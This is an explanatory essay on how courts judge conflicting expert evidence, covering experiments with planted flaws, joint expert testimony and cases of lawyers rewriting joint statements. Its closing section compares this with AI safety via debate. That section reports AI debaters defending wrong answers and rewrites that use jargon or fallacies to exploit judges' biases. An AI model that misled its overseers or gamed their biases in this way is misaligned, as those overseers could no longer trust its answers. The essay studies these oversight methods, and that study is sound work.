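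In an experiment, a researcher can get around this problem by planting a flaw in an expert's testimony. The researcher writes two versions that are identical except that the expert's study has no control group in one of them, and randomly gives each participant one version. If both groups rate the study 7 out of 10, they have missed the flaw. If an opposing expert then lowers both ratings to 5, participants have become more doubtful but no better at telling the sound study from the flawed one. If the sound study stays at 7 and the flawed one falls to 4, the opposing expert has helped them tell the two apart.

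In these experiments, a "correct" decision usually means siding with the better evidence, because a flawed study can still reach a true conclusion. Lay judges probably can't be expected to do more than that.

### Judges and lawyers miss planted flaws

In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. If a judge let some through, the Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to protect the jury. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent much of her career testing whether these safeguards work and describes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

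Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) asked judges to read about a sexual harassment case in which a social psychologist planned to testify about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affected men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound version of the study. Others read about a version with no control group, a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result), or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the outcome. The quality of the study did not affect whether the judges would admit the testimony. The experiment might have been too small to detect a difference, but Jacqueline Chorn and Kovera (2019) found much the same with a different kind of flaw, an unreliable intelligence test.

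Lawyers who read the harassment case did no better. Ninety-five per cent said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, whatever the quality of the study. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* reports that most of them explained this by saying they routinely filed such motions against unfavourable experts. A judge can therefore infer very little about the science from a motion to exclude. The questions the lawyers planned for cross-examination rarely concerned the study's design, and they challenged the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones.

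Lawyers may notice a flaw in expert testimony without raising it. Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, gave 95 attorneys a summary of expert testimony about an intelligence test. They rated the test lower when its scores were unreliable, for example because the same person might score quite differently on a second attempt. But they did not write questions that would have shown this to a jury. In a joint session, an opposing expert could raise the problem instead, but this helps only if the listener can understand it.

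Jurors notice some flaws in studies more easily than others. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, found that mock jurors rated a study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when it had a confound or a biased experimenter. In other experiments that Kovera describes, jurors also failed to notice when a control group was missing.

### Doubt without discernment

Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors judge expert evidence. Mock jurors read a transcript of a criminal trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some read no reply from the prosecution, while others read testimony from a standard opposing expert or from one who specifically addressed the defence expert's methods.

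Jurors returned more guilty verdicts when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed the methods of the defence expert's research, and whether that research was sound or flawed. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert, but no better at recognising when the scepticism was justified. In a real trial this would favour the side with the weaker science, which could reduce a sound expert's influence simply by hiring someone to disagree.

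In a 2009 article, Levett and Kovera examined why this happened. An opposing expert made jurors question whether other scientists generally accepted the research, and the jurors then doubted what both experts said. If all a juror knows is that two qualified people disagree, it makes sense to trust each of them a little less. But these jurors did not use the better reason to choose that one of the experts had given them.

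Jurors who can't choose between the experts on the evidence may fall back on what they already believe. Helm and Dunlea (2016) gave 91 mock jurors a transcript containing conflicting testimony about DNA, and the jurors tended to interpret the testimony in line with their existing attitudes. Hans describes a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one that it did not. Each group thought the study that supported its own view was more convincing, and the mixed evidence left the two groups more polarised. Professional training may not prevent this bias, since law students and state court judges in a 1999 study rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own attitudes.

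### Explaining why the flaw matters

Angela Jones and Kovera (2015) found that an opposing expert could make jurors more discerning by using a visual demonstration to show the flaws in the other expert's study and how they undermined its conclusions. The pictures may have helped, but explaining why the flaws made the result unreliable may have mattered more. In the dispute about the cracked wall, the owner's engineer might say that the builder's engineer measured the moisture in the clay only once. A judge may not see why that matters until the owner's engineer draws a graph of moisture over a year and marks the single day of the measurement, at the end of a dry summer.

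Good cross-examination can also sometimes help jurors spot flaws in expert evidence. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that scientifically informed questions helped jurors recognise the problem with a missing control group. Similar questioning did not help them recognise an unreliable psychological test or a study that failed to measure what it was supposed to. Austin's dissertation had also found no benefit for jurors evaluating an intelligence test, whether a judge or an attorney asked the informed questions. The results may differ because one question is enough to expose a missing control group ("How do you know this would not have happened anyway?"), while jurors have to learn some statistics to see what is wrong with an unreliable test.

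In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) divided 192 students into 32 juries of six, which heard a recorded trial where two experts disagreed about whether chemicals at work had caused a man's colon cancer. One expert relied on a rat study with a control group, realistic doses and peer review. The other expert's study was designed to lack all three. The researchers varied which side had the better study so that they would not mistake a preference for plaintiffs for good judgement. Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker study.

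The researchers combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a 22-point scale, on which 22 meant complete confidence in the verdict that the better study supported. In their statistical model, the questions about the flaws raised scores by 4.17 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.85 to 6.49). The difference in plain averages was much smaller, about one point both before the juries deliberated (16.3 against 15.3) and after (17.5 against 16.5). The model allows the effect to vary with deliberation and with how much a juror enjoys thinking hard, so the 4.17-point estimate may not describe the average juror.

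Jurors' ratings of the experts' credibility, on a six-point scale, are more revealing:

| Lawyers' questions | Stage | Expert with the better study | Expert with the weaker study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and fees only | Before deliberation | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| Credentials and fees only | After deliberation | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Flaws in the study as well | Before deliberation | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| Flaws in the study as well | After deliberation | 5.07 | 3.52 |

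Jurors who heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study came to trust the expert with that study less and the other expert more, whereas Levett and Kovera found general doubt. But this difference appeared only after the jurors had talked to each other. Before that, they rated the two experts almost equally. A judge who sits alone has no fellow jurors to talk to and might need another way to work through the evidence.

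The juries' verdicts were less encouraging, as only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the one that the better study supported. About a fifth could not agree within half an hour, so roughly as many must have chosen the wrong side as the right one. These verdicts are hard to reconcile with the individual scores, which still averaged about 17 out of 22 after deliberation. Many jurors may have gone along with a verdict they privately doubted.

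### Exchanging reasons on questions with a known answer

In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used questions with definite right answers. Participants had a minute to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank.

For each problem, the researchers picked two other participants as "experts" and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned money when participants answered correctly, and the other when they answered wrongly. Both were free to lie. The participants knew about this arrangement but not which expert was which. In one version, the experts just recommended an answer. In another, which is the closest to joint testimony, each expert had three chances to give reasons and respond to the other's, and the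 participants read a transcript. The researchers also tried fining experts for lying, and tried correcting their false answers before anyone heard them.

The table shows estimated average earnings per problem, in cents. "Hard" problems are those that fewer than half of unaided participants got right.

| What participants received | Lower maths scorers | Higher maths scorers | Easy problems | Hard problems |
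|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| The experts' answers | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| The experts' answers and reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Answers, with a $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Answers, with every false one corrected | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

The experts' answers alone did not help participants with lower maths scores, but adding reasons helped them a lot. For someone who answers every problem, earnings of 7 cents per problem correspond to being right 57 per cent of the time, and 27 cents to 77 per cent.

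Exchanging reasons seems to have helped both groups by about the same amount, since the estimated gap between them was 7 cents both with reasons and with no help. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude instead that it closed the gap, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Some of the lower scorers had done better on the test than 87 per cent of the people who took it nationally, so they were not an especially weak group.

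The experts' reasons helped participants on easy problems, where they needed help least. On hard problems, participants did no better with the reasons than with the experts' answers alone. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that participants could not follow the reasons, or that the experts had started accusing each other of lying. Both also happen in court, where a judge may get lost in a technical exchange or, as in *Perpetual Trustees*, see it turn into a heated quarrel.

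A small fine for lying worked much better on the hard problems, presumably because it changed what the experts said, so participants didn't have to judge the argument. Some of these estimates are erratic, however. When the researchers corrected false answers only half the time, participants lost 9 cents on each hard problem, but when they also imposed a $1 fine on the liars they caught, participants gained 43 cents.

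The fine is also difficult to copy in court. The researchers always knew who had lied because they knew the correct answer. A court usually doesn't know the answer, and an expert who is sincerely mistaken isn't lying. Unlike in real cases, one of the experts in the experiment was always trying to mislead. Two honest experts might exchange more useful reasons on a hard problem, but their disagreement might also be harder to resolve, since neither would be defending an answer they knew to be wrong.

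### Joint testimony before mock jurors

*Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub* (Krauss, Gongola and colleagues, 2018) seems to be the only direct test of joint testimony with mock jurors. The researchers presented an insanity case to 150 people called for jury service, and varied whether the two experts testified separately or jointly and whether the parties or the court had appointed them.

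Joint testimony did not improve the jurors' comprehension or change their verdicts, but it made the experts who favoured the defence seem more credible. Jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defence mattered more, affecting how well they understood the testimony, what they thought of each expert and what verdict they gave.

The rise in credibility is hard to interpret. Jurors may start out unfairly suspicious of experts who call a defendant insane, and seeing such an expert hold a serious conversation with a colleague might reduce that suspicion. Or the conversation might have made a weak opinion sound respectable. No one can prove whether a fictional defendant was insane, so even a large change in verdicts would not have shown whether jurors were deciding better or worse.

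The experiment could also have been too small to detect a real improvement. With 150 people divided between the formats, the margin of error for a difference in comprehension is at least a third of a standard deviation, about the size of a small to moderate effect.

Mock jurors are also an imperfect guide to how joint testimony works in practice. According to the Civil Jury Project, Australian courts do not use it in jury trials. The listener is normally a judge or tribunal member, who can stop an engineer to ask what a term means or why a measurement matters. Asking questions might help a judge in some of the ways deliberation helped the students in the cancer case. A researcher could test this by planting a flaw in one expert's evidence and letting some judges question the experts together while others only listen.

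## Who controls the list of agreed points

Agreed points stay off the agenda, so a mistake in one can go uncorrected for the whole hearing, as happened with the depth of the foundations in the wall case. That mistake was honest, but a point can also be listed as agreed because agreement suits the experts, or because a lawyer or client has secretly rewritten the draft.

### Why experts might agree too easily

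In his 2009 article, Edmond warned that the experts, rather than the parties or the judge, could gain control over what counts as disputed.

His argument starts from the fact that the experts meet in private. Neither the judge nor the lawyers see how the experts reached an agreement, so they can't tell whether one expert persuaded the other, gave in, or traded one point for another. The owner's engineer might accept that the tree did some of the damage if the builder's engineer accepts that the trench supports were slightly too far apart. In the joint statement, both concessions would look like technical findings.

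The experts have opposing interests in the present case because opposing parties hired them, but they may also have longer-term interests in common. Edmond imagines three neurosurgeons meeting without the lawyers or the judge. In a negligence claim, they would be discussing the care that a fourth neurosurgeon should have given, and any standard they agreed on might one day apply to them. He suggests that experts could use such meetings to limit their profession's liability and keep some disputes "in-house".

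Agreement is also convenient for the experts, because it can end the case or spare them cross-examination, and they still earn a substantial fee for their work before the trial. This incentive doesn't depend on protecting a colleague, so it applies to the two engineers as much as to the neurosurgeons.

Once the experts have signed, their agreement is hard to reopen. Edmond describes the joint report as binding in practice, even where it is not technically binding. A barrister who suspects the experts struck a bargain may also be unable to ask about it. *Patricia Andrews and Ors v Kronospan Limited* (Fontaine, 2022) quotes the English rules, which prevent anyone from referring at trial to the content of the experts' discussion unless the parties agree.

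If all this is right, agreement between opposing experts is weaker evidence of the truth than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colleague's care was acceptable in half of all cases, and that neurosurgeons who said what they thought would agree it was acceptable in 80 of every 100 cases where it was and 10 of every 100 where it was not. Their agreement would be right 89 per cent of the time. Now suppose that in half of the remaining cases they protect the colleague by calling the care acceptable anyway. They would then agree that care was acceptable in 90 of the 100 good cases and 55 of the 100 bad ones, and their agreement would be right only 62 per cent of the time.

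The same reasoning makes some agreements more convincing. If the neurosurgeons agree that their colleague was negligent, the judge has more reason to believe them, because they are agreeing against their shared interest. The judge can also be fairly confident in the engineers' agreement that the corner of the house has dropped 15 mm, because anyone can measure it again.

Edmond argues from incentives and does not document a case in which experts protected one another. In the experiment with clinicians, those who conferred disagreed as much as those who did not, so conferring doesn't automatically produce easy agreement. But none of those clinicians was judging a colleague's work.

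His interviews do show experts gaining control in a more ordinary way. At every meeting, one expert offered to write the joint report and was amazed that the other expert always accepted, because "you take control of the whole process". The writer chooses the order of the issues and the wording of each agreed point, and a busy colleague might correct only what is clearly wrong.

Another expert complained that colleagues at these meetings raised issues that no solicitor had raised, and ignored the objection that they had no right to. Sometimes a court should welcome new issues. If the builder's engineer had asked whether anyone had dug down to the foundations, the court might have avoided the wrong judgment. But experts can misuse this freedom. Rix, in *When is a summary not a summary?*, describes an expert who filled his column of a joint statement with long texts, apparently to bring in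 evidence that the court had excluded.

### Duties, reasons and questions

Defenders of conferral can reply that experts owe their first duty to the court. This duty forbids them from protecting a colleague or avoiding an awkward cross-examination, but the English rule is worded mainly to address loyalty to the client. A neurosurgeon who shares the profession's assumptions about good care may not notice any conflict with that duty.

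Experts must also give reasons, which should make a bargain harder to hide. But under the English practice direction, they need to give reasons only on the disputed points, and Edmond quotes a judge who said the same of joint reports in New South Wales's Land and Environment Court. The experts' earlier reports, and the note that English experts must add after a significant change of opinion, help expose a bargain if an engineer first called the trench supports unsafe and later accepted them, but not if the bargain concerns the foundations, on which neither engineer ever took a different view.

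The third reply is that counsel can still challenge an agreed point. In England the experts' agreement does not bind the parties unless they expressly accept it. But a party who rejects it has to argue against a statement its own expert signed, usually without another expert's support. The builder's barrister would have good reason to dispute the depth of the foundations, since shallow foundations would help clear the builder, but would first have to suspect that the plans were wrong. The engineer who could have warned the barrister has already accepted them.

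Judges can also block the challenge. One lawyer told the Civil Justice Council about a judge who refused to allow cross-examination on issues where he or she thought the joint report showed agreement. The Council warned that some points in a joint report may look agreed when they are not. For example, both engineers might sign the sentence "Movement in the clay caused the crack" when the owner's engineer means that the clay slid towards the trench and the builder's engineer means that it shrank as the tree dried it. A judge who skims the report could conclude that they now agree about the cause.

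The same thing can happen in the joint session, where an expert may seem to agree with a colleague because the judge never mentioned a fact that would have changed the expert's answer. One of the safeguards the Civil Justice Council proposed was to have counsel ask questions after each topic, which could expose this. Its draft rule expressly covered issues that the judge's questions had left out. Some respondents thought this unnecessary because a well-prepared judge would already have asked any question worth asking. That may be true of the disputed points, but the agenda comes from the list of disagreements, so even a judge who prepared it thoroughly could miss a false agreement.

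Counsel's questions are therefore a good way to correct misunderstandings, provided that someone on the legal team notices them. They work much less well when both experts sincerely believe an agreed point or want to protect it, because both will give the same answer.

### Experts chosen because they will not concede

Edmond also thought that if lawyers could not attend the meeting, they would choose experienced witnesses who understood what the case needed, would not make damaging concessions, and could keep their credibility with the judge. These are much the same litigation specialists Lord Woolf had complained about, and codes of conduct would neither sway nor expose them. A large company might not need to look for one, because it could send a consultant or employee who already knew how litigation works.

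The expert's first report adds to the pressure. The lawyers already know the expert's opinion before the meeting and may have built the case on it. An expert who changes position at the meeting may ruin the case, so Edmond expected experts to face considerable pressure to stick to their original advice. If the parties choose unyielding experts, these meetings could make disputes harder to narrow or settle.

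This prediction and the worry about easy agreement can both be true of the same meeting. An engineer might refuse to give way on the trench, which matters to the client, but readily agree that no engineer would normally check the foundations, which protects the profession. So a judge can't use the number of agreed points to tell whether a meeting went well.

There is little direct evidence that lawyers choose experts in this way. When Perillo's team asked lawyers which of six experts they would hire, joint testimony made no difference to their choice. But the case was fictional, and lawyers who repeatedly lose real cases after a concession might learn to choose differently. Some experts are still partisan. In February, gexall (2026) reported on the blog Civil Litigation Brief on a High Court decision in which both experts had "acted as surrogate advocates" for the parties instructing them.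 The ruling shows that experts' duties do not reliably prevent partisanship, but it does not show that conferral encourages it.

### Do scientists cooperate when the lawyers leave?

Judges who promoted conferral often assumed that experts would behave more like scientists away from the lawyers. Edmond traces this assumption to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1942 described an "ethos of science" with four norms. Under these norms, scientists should judge a claim by the same standards whoever makes it, share their findings, put knowledge before personal gain, and examine every claim sceptically.

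Later research found that scientists often break such norms. In the early 1970s, Ian Mitroff found that scientists at NASA did so routinely. Some of the most eminent were secretive, resented criticism and held on to favourite theories against the evidence. This did not necessarily harm their standing or lead other scientists to regard their work as unreliable.

Edmond's comparison with medical journals is more convincing. Journal editors understand the science far better than most judges do, yet leading journals still require authors to disclose conflicts of interest and commercial funding, and to register clinical trials in advance. These rules help editors spot some forms of bias, rather than relying on colleagues to keep each other honest. If specialist editors need these precautions, a judge has little reason to think that seating two experts together will be enough.

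This is a strong objection to the claim that conferral makes experts impartial, but a weaker one to conferral itself, because two stubborn experts can still discover that they started from different assumptions. The experts in the financial adviser's case didn't need to be especially disinterested to find out that they were measuring different risks.

### When lawyers or clients rewrite the statement

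Courts keep lawyers out of the drafting because lawyers might steer the statement towards their client's case. *Andrews v Kronospan* shows how lawyers can do this without attending the experts' meeting.

In 2017, 159 residents of Chirk, in north Wales, sued the owner of a wood-processing plant over dust, noise and smells. Their dust expert, Nigel Gibson, and the company's, Hugh Datson, disagreed about almost everything, including how to collect the data. Fontaine, the High Court judge managing the case, had called both experts to a hearing to explain what the trial judge would need from them. In May 2021 they began discussing a joint statement.

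Gibson secretly sent drafts to the residents' solicitors and asked for comments. The solicitors made 68 comments, mostly about typing errors and formatting, but the residents accepted that at least 16 gave advice or suggestions about the content. In one email, the solicitors suggested that he explain why residents had made so few complaints, for instance because they did not know whom to contact. Gibson also asked the solicitors to comment on one of his responses before sending it to Datson. In November he began the draft with a note he had prepared for a meeting with the residents' barrister, and a solicitor asked him to remove it before Datson saw it.

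The residents admitted serious breaches of the rules but argued that Gibson should remain their expert. He had worked on the case for more than three years, at a cost of about £255,000, and they said the comments had changed his position on only one point. The company could also cross-examine him about any change. Fontaine replied that she could not tell whether his views had changed, because he had given no evidence about it. She thought he saw himself as the residents' advocate, and she revoked their permission to use his evidence.

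She allowed the residents to find another expert, because no trial date had been set and an independent laboratory had already analysed the dust. She wrote that the residents would have had no expert evidence if the exchanges had come out only during the trial. The 16 residents whose claims went to trial as test cases lost in September 2025, according to Cobden House's *Michael Jones successfully defends Kronospan in long running nuisance group action*. The trial judge found the residents' own evidence largely unreliable, so it is hard to say whether changing experts affected the result.

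Other courts have been more lenient or stricter, depending on how far the interference went. In *BDW Trading v Integral Geotechnique* (2018), an expert changed a draft after sending it to his side's solicitors. The judge let the evidence stand because the expert had not known the rule or significantly changed his opinion. In *Glover v Fluid* (2024), a dispute over damage from a new basement, the judge found "substantial and impermissible interference" by a law firm. Legal Futures' *Leading firm apologises to court for interfering with expert's statement* reports that the judge found no evidence that the firm had tried to change the engineer's opinion. The court let the homeowners replace the engineer.

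The client can also interfere. In *Dana v Freudenberg* (2021), the defendant company took a direct part in drafting the joint statement, and the judge excluded its expert evidence, according to Freshfields' *Avoiding own goals in UK litigation*. *Marples v Secretary of State for Education* (Rajah, 2025) was an even more blatant case. Peter Marples, a claimant and trained accountant, made around 150 amendments to the joint statements of his side's accounting expert, according to FE Week's *Judge finds no grudge as DfE defeats Marples 37m 3aaa claim*.

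The opposing expert's signature did not prevent this. Harries and Hague (2026) report in *Expert Evidence* that the final statement, which both experts signed, kept many passages almost exactly as Marples had written them. The judge called this "a deliberate, cynical, planned breach" of the rules and refused to let the claimants rely on their expert. An opposing expert can object to a statement's content but may be unable to tell who wrote the other side's part of it.

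Sometimes the wording of a joint statement suggests that a lawyer or client has interfered with it. The Expert Witness Institute's *When lawyers interfere with a joint statement* reports that in *Glover*, the nature and language of the changes between the third and fourth drafts made the other side's engineer suspicious. In *BDW*, the expert revealed the solicitors' comments only under cross-examination at the trial. Nobody knows how many lawyers or clients have interfered undetected.

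These rulings also can't show whether lawyers distort joint statements more often than experts do. A solicitor's comments leave emails and marked-up drafts that a court can order a party to produce. A private bargain between two experts may leave no record, and the rules discourage anyone from asking about it. Courts would therefore find more interference by lawyers even if experts distorted statements just as often.

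### Private or observed meetings

Privacy makes it easier for experts to try out a concession. The builder's engineer might say, "If your measurements are right, I would have to reconsider the supports," and then find a fault in the measurements. If lawyers were listening, the engineer would be safer saying nothing. But an observer could notice if the engineers traded concessions, or if the junior one gave in to a former teacher.

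The danger of hidden pressure is greater when one side has far better resources. In 2001 James Wood, a senior judge in New South Wales, proposed cautiously extending these meetings to criminal cases. He suggested that a prosecution expert's explanation might dispel a defence expert's doubts, so that the accused could plead guilty early and receive a lighter sentence. Edmond objected that the state usually has more experts and money than the accused, and that a meeting could alert prosecutors to weaknesses in their evidence. If a defence expert rightly doubted the evidence but gave in to a more experienced laboratory scientist, people outside the meeting might never know.

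English and Australian rules mostly favour privacy, though they differ in how much the lawyers can see and do:

| Question | England | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Can lawyers attend the meeting? | Only if the court orders it, or the parties and experts all agree | Usually not |
| Can they see a draft? | Yes, where necessary | The Federal Court's draft instructions keep drafts from them |
| Can they influence the content? | They can help identify issues, but can suggest changes only if the draft might seriously mislead the court | The Federal Court forbids them to encourage an expert not to agree |
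| Can anyone refer to the discussion at trial? | Only if the parties agree | The same in New South Wales |
| Does an agreed point bind the parties? | Only if they expressly accept it | In Western Australia's tribunal, a party needs permission to present evidence against it |

The English limit on suggesting changes comes from the guide to the Technology and Construction Court, which hears building and engineering disputes. Fontaine cites a standard commentary that describes it as useful in other courts too. A lawyer with a serious concern must raise it with all the experts involved in the statement. The judge in *BDW* wanted lawyers to do this openly, so that everyone, including the trial judge, could see what had changed. Under this rule, the builder's solicitor could point out that the engineers had misread a building regulation, but could not privately coach one of them on how to defend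 the trench.

Open comments deal with the lawyers' influence but leave the experts' bargaining private. A neutral chair, whom Western Australia's tribunal can already appoint, could watch for pressure without reporting every tentative concession to the parties. This would work best if the chair knew the subject. Someone who knew nothing about foundations might notice that one engineer kept interrupting the other, but not that they had both overlooked the same thing. A chair from the same profession would be more likely to notice the oversight, but might share the profession's interests.

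Courts could learn more about agreed points without observing the experts' meeting by requiring the experts to state the evidence for each point, whether either of them had checked it independently, and what would change their minds. Two neurosurgeons determined to protect a colleague could still invent plausible reasons, but they would have to state them, and another specialist could then examine them. In the wall case, both engineers cited the house plans for the depth of the foundations, and a judge who knew no engineering could have asked whether anyone had dug a hole to check.

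## AI models arguing before a weaker judge

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers usually choose questions with known answers so they can count how often the judge is right, which the court surveys could not do.

Debate has helped most reliably when the debaters could quote evidence that the judge had not seen. Results have been much more mixed when the judge has all the evidence but struggles to interpret it. A court listening to two engineers is often in the second position, and so is a person overseeing a more capable model.

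### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two models take turns making a limited number of short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one model can win only if the other loses, training on many debates should make both better at winning.

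Suppose the owner of the cracked wall asks two models what caused the damage. One says the trench did, because its supports were too far apart. The other replies that the building regulations allow that spacing. The first answers that the regulation covers only trenches up to a metre deep, and this one was two metres deep. The owner knows no engineering but can read one line of the regulations and look up the depth of the trench. OpenAI's main hope for the method is that, when the full reasoning is too long to show a person, the debaters can move in this way to simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach one the person can judge.

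Supporters expect the honest debater to have an advantage. A false answer normally depends on at least one false claim, and the opponent needs to find only one. The dishonest debater may then need another false claim to protect the first, which gives the opponent another claim to attack. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, models trained to win debates should learn to give true answers, even to questions the judge could not answer alone.

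Irving and his colleagues also drew an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can check answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which researchers believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes questions about who would win certain board games with perfect play, where a full analysis would be too long to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in an idealised setting, inspecting a very small part of the debate transcript can be enough for the judge.

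This argument needs a judge who recognises a flaw once somebody points to it, and Levett and Kovera's mock jurors often did not.

### More like a trial than a joint session

Debate resembles joint testimony because each model can answer the other directly. Otherwise it is closer to a traditional adversarial trial. In most experiments the researchers assign each debater an answer, so one of them has to defend a wrong answer. The debaters do not confer beforehand, write a joint statement or change sides.

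The debaters also have no reason to say what they agree on. The two engineers agreed that the corner of the house had dropped 15 mm, but a debater might try to leave the judge unsure about that if the doubt helped it win.

Debate allows a kind of questioning that is impossible in court. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which one debater can cross-examine a copy of the other from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen how the argument developed, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. An expert witness in court remembers the earlier argument and can avoid answers that would now hurt him.

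Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as this judge. Experimenters typically make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge would be right half the time by always believing the consultant.

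### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

Irving and his colleagues first tested debate on a small image classifier, which had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two agents took turns choosing the pixels, each trying to make it output a different digit, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not misdescribe them, so this was a much easier test than an argument in words.

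In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to difficult questions about a text. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues held longer debates about short stories, in which the judge could question the debaters between turns but could read only the passages they quoted. Judges were more accurate with two human debaters than with one human consultant. Many of the judges' mistakes with a consultant arose because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted. Debates between GPT-4 models did not show the same benefit.

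Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in 2024, again with stories hidden from the judge. According to Quanta Magazine, weaker models judging debates between persuasive models were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent without debate. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that debate also beat consultancy when people were judging, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. This improvement means that persuasive skill helped true answers more than false ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported a similar benefit from training the debaters, also with hidden stories.

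A judge who has not read a story can usually understand the right quotation from it, but someone who knows no soil mechanics may read a whole soil report and still not know what it implies. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something closer to the second case, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the stories were hidden from the judge. The results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

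Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. Kenton's team therefore also let the models choose which answer to argue for, and found that debate still convinced judges of the wrong answer less often. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that researchers should compare the methods by how much better a model does when it argues for the truth, rather than by judge accuracy. Suppose a consultant is right half the time, and persuades the judge 80 per cent of the time when right and 60 per cent when wrong. The judge is right 60 per cent of the time, but arguing for the truth raises the consultant's chance of persuading the judge by only 20 percentage points.

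### People judging AI debates

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate outperformed consultancy by 10 per cent overall. It helped people with mainstream beliefs most (15.2 per cent), but also helped sceptics who started with the wrong answer (4.7 per cent).

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

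Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy, but only the rise was statistically significant. The rise is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point gap between their final scores is well within the margin of error. Guessing would have been right half the time, so people went from worse than guessing before the debate to a little better after it.

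The judges' confidence was more useful. In a larger sample of people who had read debates, 61.3 per cent were right overall, but 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right. An overseer could accept only these confident verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate did not help, although discussion had helped the student jurors in the cancer case distinguish between the two experts.

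Debaters can also win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to use facts from the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, for example by adding jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. They rewrote the right side's arguments in some debates and the wrong side's in others.

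The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary padding or jargon probably has less effect. But training models to win debates would also select for whatever sways the judge.

Liu's participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The researchers interpret this as a strong effect of speaking order, like the one some expert witnesses complained about. However, the truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. An earlier experiment with AI judges, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*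 (2025), found an advantage for the second speaker instead.

In Liu's results, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others who gave reasons. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help, although those who cited it may just have been better judges. A researcher could test this by giving the instruction to half the judges.

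### Weaker models as judges

An overseer who used AI judges could settle far more debates than people have time to read. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models, with these results:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
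| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
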